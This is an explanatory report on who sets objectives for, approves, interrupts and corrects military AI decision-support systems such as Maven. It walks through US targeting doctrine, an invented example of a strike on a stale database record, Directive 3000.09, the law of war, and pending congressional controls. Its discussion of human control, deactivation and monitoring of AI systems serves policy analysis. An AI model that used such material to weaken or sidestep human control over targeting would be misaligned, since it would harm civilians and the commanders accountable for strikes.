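# Who holds authority over military AI decision-support systems: objectives, approvals, interruption and correction

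## What the systems do and who takes part in a strike decision

A military AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers detections, rankings or courses of action to a person who decides. Armed forces use these systems for logistics, maintenance and wargaming, and to find and rank targets and plan attacks on them. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System (Maven), a US platform from the company Palantir that merges data feeds, shows possible targets and supports strike planning. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US intelligence chief put Maven's active users at 20,000 in 2025, and that every combatant command (a headquarters that runs US operations in one region or field) held licences by early 2026. Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender differ substantially from Maven in design, but they also combine intelligence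 to support targeting.

Officials who defend these systems emphasize that a person makes the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His assurance covers only the decision to fire, but authority over a decision-support system consists of four powers: setting the objectives that a strike serves, approving actions, interrupting the system or an action, and correcting errors in the records or the model. Different offices may hold these powers. For example, a commander may approve a strike based on a database record that only an intelligence agency on another continent can amend.

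### From data feed to proposed strike

Maven and similar systems take in satellite and drone imagery, sensor and intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units, weather and supply data, and sometimes social media posts. The software then links items about the same place or object and keeps the linked data up to date in a shared store.

Object detection finds candidate targets in images. Developers train a model on labelled pictures. The model then marks shapes in a new image and gives each one a label, such as "tank", with a confidence score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong labels, and that a model trained on pictures taken in winter or in Europe may fail to find tanks in a desert.

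The platform overlays detections, reports and database records on a map, which engineers call fusion. An operator who selects a building can then see the vehicles a model has marked in its yard, a radio signal from the same street and an entry an analyst wrote years earlier. Layers that agree appear to corroborate one another, even when they draw on the same original report.

Ranking orders the candidates by the commander's priorities. It also affects which candidates get attention, because the user studies the top of the list and may never reach the bottom. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, sort the functions of decision-support software into describing, predicting and recommending, and one product may do all three. Some systems can flag a person as a potential target because data on his daily habits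 resemble data on people already under suspicion.

For each target, the software can suggest which units are in range and which weapons they have. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI tools can reliably do weaponeering, which means choosing the type and number of munitions for a given effect, and would leave it to experienced staff. They are far more confident that AI tools can schedule aircraft, a task they compare to the routing problems that parcel companies solve every day.

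Language models can summarise reports, draft orders and answer an officer's questions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Because language models can produce fluent statements with no basis in the data, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would confine them to narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of a document that allies may read.

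Once a person approves Maven's proposal, the software automatically sends the target information and the fire order to artillery units through a direct link to the Army's artillery control system. Commanders value the saving in time and staff. In 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That comparison measures labour but not the rate of correct or mistaken targets, and some of the 1,980 people no longer needed may once have caught errors. The idea of automating this work is older than Maven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for joint targeting, already urged commanders to automate steps where they could while keeping up "due diligence in analysis".

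### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision-support system produces an output for a person to interpret. Blanchard and Bruun point out that this changes how a mistake does harm. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. An autonomous weapon works during the execution of a mission, whereas decision-support software can also be used in target development, planning and the assessment afterwards.

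In practice the difference can depend on a setting. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's class can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it.

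In the debate over weapons, a human is said to be *in the loop* when a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. Of the four powers, this person holds approval. A human is *on the loop* when the system can proceed by itself under a person's supervision. That person holds the power of interruption, sometimes with only a short time in which to veto. Neither term identifies who set the objective or who must correct the data.

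Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. She argues that the loop model takes little account of human skills and limits and draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. She also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which grows under pressure. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that the software has framed the choice before the human arrives at it. Both arguments are persuasive that software influences the decision, since nobody can approve an option that never reached the screen. They do not establish how often officers approve without checking, which only experiments and observation can show.

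### The people in the chain

The *mission authority* is the political leader or commander who sets the objective and the limits on force. In US operations, the President and the Secretary of Defense give strategic guidance, and a joint force commander, who leads units from several services, turns it into military objectives. The *approval authority* is the commander or delegate entitled to approve a target or strike. One officer often holds both positions, but the joint force commander may delegate approval.

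*Intelligence analysts* assemble the case that a place or person is a military target. The *operator* is the analyst or targeting officer who defines the system's search, opens the results and decides which to pass on. A target nomination is a proposal to attack a particular object or person, together with the supporting intelligence. The *legal adviser*, called the staff judge advocate in US headquarters, reviews the selection of targets and advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision.

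Two further participants are absent when a strike is decided, but their earlier choices can affect the decision. The *program office* funds, configures, tests and updates the system but does not command operations. The *supplier* is the company that provides the platform or an AI model inside it, as Palantir does for Maven. Blanchard and Bruun observe that these systems can require decisions about general types of target during design and development, long before anyone has identified a specific building. For example, if a program office sets the confidence level below which the screen hides a detection, it determines in advance which detections operators will not see.

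### The targeting cycle

US doctrine defines a target as any entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander considers for possible engagement. NATO's definition is wider and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability for a specific effect. The United States reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations.

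The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide targeting into six phases, which may overlap. Staff use deliberate targeting for targets they know about in time to plan, and dynamic targeting for those that come up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply to both, but staff may know less about a dynamic target when the attack begins.

**Objective.** In phase 1, the joint force commander issues objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets, and says who else may validate targets or approve the target list.

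In phase 2, **target development**, analysts study how the adversary's systems work, such as an air defence network, and which parts matter most. Once they identify a possible target, they open an electronic target folder for its intelligence, planning and legal information. The commander may, but need not, ask intelligence agencies to vet a target with a high risk of mischaracterisation. An agency's doubts do not limit the commander's authority to attack. Validation follows, usually by a board, which checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

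**Legal and civilian-harm review.** This review takes place over several phases. The legal adviser should be available at every level of command, and validation is partly a legal test. In phase 3, planners match weapons to the target, and trained staff estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and their property. The doctrine forbids commanders to base the decision on a number alone. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

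**Approval.** In phase 4, the joint force commander or a delegate receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and approves, rejects or changes it. Commanders therefore often approve planned strikes as a list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. Its standard timetable runs 72 hours from guidance to the start of execution, and staff lock the target list 36 hours before execution begins.

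**Execution.** In phase 5, units plan and carry out their missions. They must confirm that the target matches the folder's description and location, and that attacking it still serves the objective. Component commanders, who lead the air, land or naval part of the force, can normally make changes on the day. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer a lawful military objective, forces must cancel or suspend the attack.

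**Assessment.** In phase 6, analysts estimate what the strike achieved and judge whether the commander should order another. Their findings inform the next round of planning.

### The target database and the no-strike list

Planned targets are rarely new discoveries. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, each regional combatant command keeps a database of targets related to its war plans, often built up over years of peace, and can give a subordinate commander a ready list with folders. Each folder carries an identifier from a national database. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's agency for foreign military intelligence, supplies much of the underlying analysis, and other organisations cover their own areas of expertise. *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base*, an undated trade article from OODA Loop, describes the agency's Modernized Integrated Database as an old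 system for information on foreign forces and infrastructure, including tanks and aircraft.

Responsibility for the data is therefore divided among the analyst who wrote an entry, the agency that maintains it and the headquarters that relies on it, who may never deal with one another. An old entry can also pass a location check and still be wrong about how a building is used, because the coordinates stay correct for decades while the occupants change.

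The no-strike list contains objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of neutral states. The commander's intelligence staff develop and maintain it, and the doctrine calls for continuous updates. The operations staff manage a separate list of restricted targets, which are valid targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on a certain type of munition.

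A building's protection does not depend on whether it is on the no-strike list. An unlisted clinic is still protected, because the lack of an entry shows only that nobody has recorded a reason to spare it. A listed building may lose its protection if an enemy uses it for military purposes, but staff must then request its removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike on it.

### An invented example: the depot at the edge of town

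Suppose that rockets are landing on a port and a joint force commander orders the air component to stop them within a week. The target database lists a building at the edge of a nearby town as a depot where the enemy army repairs rocket launchers. An operator searches the decision-support system for launcher sites. A model has marked four launchers in the building's yard on that morning's satellite image. The system shows these detections with the database entry and an intercepted radio call, and ranks the building third of forty candidates.

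An intelligence analyst looks at the image, reads the folder and nominates the building. A validation board, with the legal adviser present, judges that the depot contributes to enemy military action and finds no entry for it on the no-strike list. Nobody asks other agencies to vet the target, because the record looks ordinary. A planner proposes one small bomb, and a certified estimator expects damage to an empty shed next door. The commander approves a list of 180 targets, with the depot at number 22. On the day of the strike, the aircrew check that the building matches the picture in the folder, then release the bomb. A drone image shows a collapsed roof, and an analyst records the depot as out of action.

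The table shows who holds each power at each step. It follows US doctrine where that doctrine names an office. The entries for the analyst, the aircrew, the program office and the supplier are assumptions made for this example.

| Step | Sets the objective | Approves | Can interrupt | Corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Joint force commander, within limits from the President | The same commander | The commander or a superior | The commander, by new guidance |
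| Target development | Operator, by framing the search within that guidance | Validation board, for entry on the target list | Analyst, by withholding the nomination | Intelligence agency (record); program office and supplier (model) |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | No change | Nobody yet; advisers and estimators inform the commander | Legal adviser may object; the commander decides | Estimator (damage estimate); intelligence staff (no-strike list) |
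| Approval | No change | Joint force commander, for the whole list | The commander, by deleting the entry | Operations staff (target list) |
| Execution | No change | Air component commander, for changes on the day | Air component commander, operations staff, aircrew | Intelligence staff, if word reaches them in time |
| Assessment | Commander, who chooses whether to strike again | Commander, for any new attack | Commander, by holding back a second strike | Intelligence agency (record); program office and supplier (model) |

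Suppose the army left two years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody updated the database. This is a *source-data error*, meaning a wrong, old or missing record in the data the system uses. The error is there before the operator begins the search, and it carries through every later step. The planner chooses a bomb for a workshop, the estimator counts the people expected in a workshop, and the aircrew compare the building with a picture of the same building. All the software has worked as intended. Even the assessment after the strike may miss the error, because the roof has collapsed as the commander wanted.

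A *model error* is a wrong detection, ranking or text that an AI model produces from the data it was given. In the example, the image could be accurate, but the four vehicles that the model labels as launchers could be water tankers. If the model makes this mistake because its developers trained it on pictures from another climate, the cause lies in the training data, but the fault still reaches the operator as a model error. A language model could make the problem worse if its summary in the folder states as fact that launchers are present when the detection was doubtful. The old record and the false detection would then appear to support each other, and an analyst looking for a second source would believe he had found one.

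An *integration error* is a failure to pass correct information between databases, models and screens. An analyst at another headquarters might learn of the clinic and add it to the no-strike list the evening before the strike, while the air planners keep working from the previous day's copy. A cancellation might also leave the operations centre but never reach the aircrew, so the strike goes ahead even though someone has used the power to interrupt it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the first problem in present practice, where staff keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides that come to differ between commands. They expect a single shared platform to remove much of this problem, but they also list the risk that officers will assume the system has already cross-checked everything and stop checking for themselves.

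## What directives, doctrine and the law of war assign

The depot example took the offices for most of the commander's decisions from US doctrine, but it assumed the powers of the analyst, the aircrew, the program office and the supplier. Pentagon directives and AI principles, the law of war, allied policies and bills before Congress might fill these gaps. These texts are the best evidence of who is supposed to hold each power, but they don't show that anyone used it on a given day. In 2026 the US government was rewriting several of them.

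### Targeting doctrine

The public can read only the 2018 edition of Joint Publication 3-60, which gives approval to the joint force commander or a delegate. The Joint Staff has since revised the doctrine, most recently in September 2024 and April 2026. Bloomberg reporters read the April text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. By that account, commanders remain "responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, whatever automated tools their staff use, and also answer for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Authority over objectives and approvals therefore appears unchanged.

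Political leaders limit the commander's choices through the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom troops may use force. For example, according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a reference work for US military lawyers, a rule may put certain targets or weapons off limits to influence world opinion or to keep a conflict from escalating. A decision-support system could rank a bridge as the top target for sound military reasons even though such a rule protects it, so someone must either enter the rule in the system or remember it.

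Like joint doctrine, the US Air Force's *AFDP 3-84 Legal Support* treats judge advocates as advisers, so a lawyer can warn the commander against a strike but cannot veto it.

The April 2026 edition also has a new chapter on the future of targeting. It contrasts today's "human in the loop" practice, in which a person initiates an action, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". With those systems, the person would be able to interrupt an action but would no longer approve it first. The chapter is a forecast and authorises no particular system. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but that statement does not define which decisions are critical.

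On correction, the April text gives AI a larger role in closing gaps in intelligence and comparing data from several platforms. Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public maps, which would flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the clinic in the depot example, but someone would still have had to amend the record.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

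The US Department of Defense's main rule on autonomy is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which it first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the new edition added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 US statement that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon's operating environment. The requirement also does not amount to a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons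 Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The April 2026 doctrine does use the phrase, but to describe current practice.

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Autonomous weapons select their own targets, while semi-autonomous systems engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised systems fall between the two, because they can select and engage targets by themselves while a person watches and can intervene.

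The directive has nothing to add on setting military objectives. On the other three powers, its provisions are mostly about design:

- **Approval.** People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, a duty that the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) describes as carried over from the earlier edition. Senior officials must also approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. They approve a type of weapon, and no strike.
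- **Interruption.** A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- **Correction.** The department must test a weapon realistically before fielding and test it again after changes. These provisions cover faults in the weapon, including its software, but do not make anyone responsible for an old entry in a target database.

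The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, with its reasons and the expected duration.

In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. There appears to be no public report of a new edition, so the update is either overdue or unannounced, and outsiders still have to judge the Pentagon's conduct against the 2023 text.

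### Does the directive reach software that only recommends?

The case against applying the directive to Maven is that it governs weapon systems, and Maven carries no munition. Even the semi-autonomous category is for systems that engage targets, which a ranked list of buildings does not do. Members of the House Armed Services Committee evidently read the directive this way, because they proposed extending it to planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, called this a "big change".

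The case that the directive covers decision-support software rests on two definitions. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with all the related equipment, materials, services and personnel needed for self-sufficiency. Software that feeds targets to a gun could count as related equipment. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous system includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise the ones selected. Maven performs the same tasks. But performing the same tasks as a weapon system does not make something a weapon system, since a spotter with binoculars also cues targets. The case against coverage is stronger than the case for it when software only displays its output on a screen.

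Whether the platform counts as part of a weapon is less clear when it passes an approved target to one, as Maven does through its link to the Army's artillery control system. A lawyer could argue that the platform, the link and the gun form one combination that finds, selects and hits a target, and that reviewing the gun alone would miss the part most likely to go wrong. Another could argue that only the gun is the weapon and that Maven just relays information faster. The first view fits the dictionary definition better, particularly where no person re-enters or checks the data between the two systems.

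Even so, coverage would change less than its supporters might hope. If a person has selected each target, the combination is semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous systems without an autonomous mode are exempt from senior review. Coverage would therefore subject Maven to the rules on design, testing, interfaces and training, but would not require senior officials to approve it. Coverage would have its largest effect if commanders stopped approving each target, as in the April 2026 doctrine's vision of AI that initiates an action while a person monitors. The combination could then select and engage targets on its own, and senior officials would have to approve it unless another exemption applied.

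An approval can also become outdated before the weapon reaches its target. Just Security's article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt them individually, and whether the commander's original selection still covers what they find. The same problem would arise if a decision-support platform sent a target to a weapon with some freedom to search.

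Clark gives a practical reason to extend the rules. Conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, whose disagreements act as checks, but software can consider the same factors without anyone being able to see how it reached its answer. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but worries that lawmakers may be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve.

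The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction on civilian harm, avoids the definitional problem because its scope depends on the operation, not on whether the target came from a machine, a database or an officer's notes. It applies to military operations that involve force under rules of engagement and can harm civilians, with exclusions such as detention.

NSPM-11 also ordered a policy on the use of AI in national security systems. The legal definition of these systems, as summarized by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), includes information systems for the command and control of military forces, so Maven very probably qualifies. The policy and a classified annex were both due within 90 days, so some of the rules for decision support may be classified.

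### The "governable" principle and the 2026 strategy

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to both combat and non-combat uses, so they cover decision-support software whether or not it counts as a weapon. Under the responsible principle, personnel must exercise appropriate judgment and care. The governable principle requires engineers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if the systems behave in unintended ways.

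The governable principle is the clearest American text on interruption, but it requires that a system can be deactivated without specifying who may do it. An operator might be able to close the program on his own screen, while only the program office can withdraw a faulty model from every headquarters. Deactivation is also less effective for decision support than for a weapon. Switching off a drone ends its attack, but if Maven is switched off at noon, the target list it helped produce at eleven remains, and someone must still find the affected targets and hold back the strikes.

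Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 shifted the emphasis to rapid adoption of AI, including agents for battle management and decision support. Lawfare reports that his definition of responsible AI centres on "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely". The strategy assigns none of the four powers over a strike. It did not openly repeal the 2020 principles, and the 2023 directive still incorporates them, including the provision for switching a system off.

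The NSPM-11 memorandum requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This covers interruption and correction, but the memorandum does not assign either to a specific officer. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for legal and civil-liberties obligations. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance.

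NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from a company that withdraws its product in wartime. However, a supplier that knows how to fix a serious model error may still have to wait for an official's consent before changing the deployed model.

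A narrower rule covers software that AI tools help to write. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Development teams remain accountable for the code, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and each project must record the models, versions and significant datasets it used. These records would help a program office trace a software fault, but the instruction does not cover how officers use the software's recommendations.

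### The duty to take precautions in attack

The law of war's main rule on care in targeting is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise incidental civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law of war has no separate rule for decision-support software, so these duties still bind anyone who relies on a machine's recommendation.

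The words "plan or decide upon" in Article 57 can cover more people than the approval authority. Switzerland once entered a reservation that limited the duties to commanders at battalion or group level and above, but withdrew it in 2005. A targeting officer who selects the aim point and the munition is planning an attack in the ordinary sense. The analyst whose nomination determines what the commander sees is arguably planning one too. A program office that set a confidence threshold a year earlier is much harder to include, because its staff were not planning any particular attack. Article 57 also imposes a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, but it does not specify who must do what to meet that duty.

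The United Kingdom, a party to the treaty, interprets "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. On this reading, software can raise the standard but also make it harder to meet. If software lets an officer compare a database entry with last week's imagery in 30 seconds, a failure to do so is difficult to excuse. But he may not have those 30 seconds if the same software delivers hundreds of nominations in an hour. A commander cannot fairly treat that lack of time as unavoidable when the headquarters chose the pace.

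Article 57 also requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The British government understands this duty to bind only people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, it would not bind an analyst who learns of the clinic but cannot contact the air operations centre. The treaty does not expressly require anyone to amend the database afterwards, but a headquarters that left a known error in place would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible before the next strike.

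When several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the law of war requires the attacker to select the one that endangers civilians least. A system that ranks objectives only by military value could hide the safer option far down its list.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It accepts the duty to take feasible precautions as customary law, which binds all states, but it does not accept every word of Article 57. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* describes the standard as due regard or diligence rather than an absolute requirement to do everything possible. The US government has denied that customary law requires attackers to choose the objective whose attack would endanger civilians least, though such a choice may be a feasible precaution in a given case. Under the manual's July 2023 revision, decision-makers must presume that persons and objects are protected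 unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

That presumption alone would not have protected the clinic in the depot example, because the stale entry was information indicating a military use. The legal question would be whether the officers could reasonably rely on the entry without checking its age. The manual also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons rather than weapons, so Maven can neither satisfy nor breach them. This does not settle who would be liable after a wrongful strike.

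### Does the software need a legal weapons review?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state to examine any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by this article, but its own policy has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. The review covers whether forces may have the weapon, means or method at all, not whether they may use it against a particular target.

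Decision-support software does not fit the word "weapon" well, since it cannot injure anyone until a person or another machine acts on its output. "Means or method of warfare" is a broader term. The argument for including the software is that a system that determines which buildings a commander sees as possible targets, in what order and with which bomb recommended, can shape how an army fights more than a new fuse does. The counter-argument is that maps, radios and spreadsheets also shape how armies fight, and no one submits those for a weapons review. Most platforms also have many uses, and one that ranks targets may also schedule fuel trucks.

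A sensible test for whether software needs review is what it does, rather than which product it is. The case for review is strong where software identifies people or objects for attack, recommends munitions or transmits orders to a weapon, and weak where it manages the movement of supplies. Reviewers would need to know how often a classifier confuses civilian and military vehicles, on what terrain, and whether operators can see how uncertain its classifications are. They would also have to repeat the review after material updates, because a new model may make different mistakes even if the interface stays the same.

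Recent Pentagon practice leans towards fewer and faster reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone equipment. Under the order, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days once they have the facts they need. It exempts passive sensors and other non-weapons from lengthy review. The order does not cover Maven, but officials who applied the same logic to targeting software would probably treat it like the sensors.

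### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence avoids the American scope problem because its AI policy is not limited to weapons. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, applies across the ministry's AI work, including software that only advises. It implements principles from 2022 that call for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

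JSP 936 also requires the ministry's major organisations to have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how their projects apply the AI principles. This is the closest any of these rules comes to assigning correction to a named person, since the officer's concerns include flawed models and unsuitable training data. However, the officer has no authority to approve or stop a strike, and operational commanders keep both powers.

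NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in October 2021 and kept them in its revised AI strategy of July 2024. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability closely resembles the Pentagon's principle and includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The principles call for clear human responsibility but do not assign it to a particular office. In a coalition, an American agency may own the record, a NATO headquarters may run the software and a third country's aircraft may carry the bomb. The principles do not specify which of them must act on a reported error.

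### Human-control provisions in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress could fill some of the American gaps through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. The House and Senate have taken different approaches.

The House Armed Services Committee focused on which AI systems to cover. Its draft would direct the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for those that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, expressly including target development and weaponeering. Maven would plainly fall within that wording, but the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines require. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House draft for failing to strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons.

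The Senate Armed Services Committee focused on what the controls must do. Its text, completed on 10 June, would require human supervision, methods for intervention or termination, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would check performance in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft would also bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This would write the old, undefined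 phrase into law, and the list of required functions would give it some content.

The Senate provisions, which largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, might cover decision support, depending on their wording. The bill text published by Senator Coons (2026) applies to an "artificial intelligence capability" as well as an autonomous weapon, and requires a design that lets "commanders, operators, and analysts" exercise judgment during planning as well as use. Including analysts matters because they often see the machine's output first. However, BillTrack50's (2026) summary of what appears to be the same bill lists an exception for unarmed platforms. The exception presumably means unarmed vehicles and aircraft, but a supplier might argue that it also covers software.

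Other senators offered stricter or more precise proposals, which Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Adam Schiff's would require operators to be able to terminate or disable a system, and would distinguish human from machine actions. Elissa Slotkin's would require proof that certain systems make no more errors than trained operators. Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), would require training and design that help commanders understand a weapon's operational context. As Just Security observes, none of the proposals settles how much time or information a person needs for review to work, so an officer who could lawfully override a system but had only four seconds per target would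 satisfy much of their text.

None of these provisions had become law as of the latest public reports, from October 2026. The House passed its bill, which includes a programme to track and remedy AI incidents, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A Senate vote to open debate on its own version had failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, and BillTrack50 (2026) shows that senators withdrew the motion to proceed on 23 July. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). Both chambers must agree on a final text before it can go to the President.

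### Rules against powers

| Rule | Sets the objective | Approves | Can interrupt | Corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US joint targeting doctrine (2018 text; April 2026 edition unpublished) | Joint force commander, under political guidance | Joint force commander or delegate | Commander; units must cancel if the target is no longer lawful | Intelligence staff (no-strike list); agencies (their own records) |
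| Directive 3000.09 (weapon systems; update ordered) | No provision | Commanders and operators use "appropriate" judgment; senior officials approve some weapon types | Operators can deactivate; the weapon must stop or seek input outside its limits | Testing before fielding and after changes; no duty for target records |
| 2020 AI principles | No provision | Personnel use appropriate judgment; no office named | Ability to deactivate required; no office named | Ability to detect unintended consequences required; no office named |
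| January 2026 AI strategy | No provision for strikes | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| NSPM-11 | No provision for strikes | Commanders remain accountable; no strike authority assigned | Government must be able to act; suppliers must not disable systems | Corrective ability required; suppliers need consent for material changes |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 (US accepts a customary duty, in narrower terms) | Choose the least dangerous of similar objectives; US disputes this as custom | Those who plan or decide must verify | Attack must stop if the error becomes apparent | No express duty to amend records |
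| Legal weapons review | No provision | Lawyers assess the weapon, not the strike | No provision | New review after material changes, where policy requires it |
| UK JSP 936 | No provision for strikes | Operational commanders keep this power | Human control required; operational commanders halt strikes | Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees projects |
| NATO principles | No provision | Human responsibility required; no office named | Ability to deactivate required; no office named | Traceability and bias mitigation required; no office named |
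| Fiscal 2027 bill (not law in October 2026) | No provision identified | Senate: commanders and operators hold "ultimate human responsibility" | Senate: intervention or termination, with manual control | House: incident programme; Senate: incident repository |

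## What programme memos, contracts and court filings show

The depot example assumed that the program office and the supplier would correct a faulty model. None of the rules in the table above names either of them for Maven, so this section relies on budget statements, a Pentagon memo, licence agreements and filings in two lawsuits. These documents identify who manages the software, who accepts its security risk and what a supplier can do after the military has installed its model. Some of the court filings are sworn, which gives them more weight than a press statement, although each side chose what to include.

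### How Maven passed between offices

Project Maven began in April 2017, under Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Google, the original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. The project belonged to the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence and Security.

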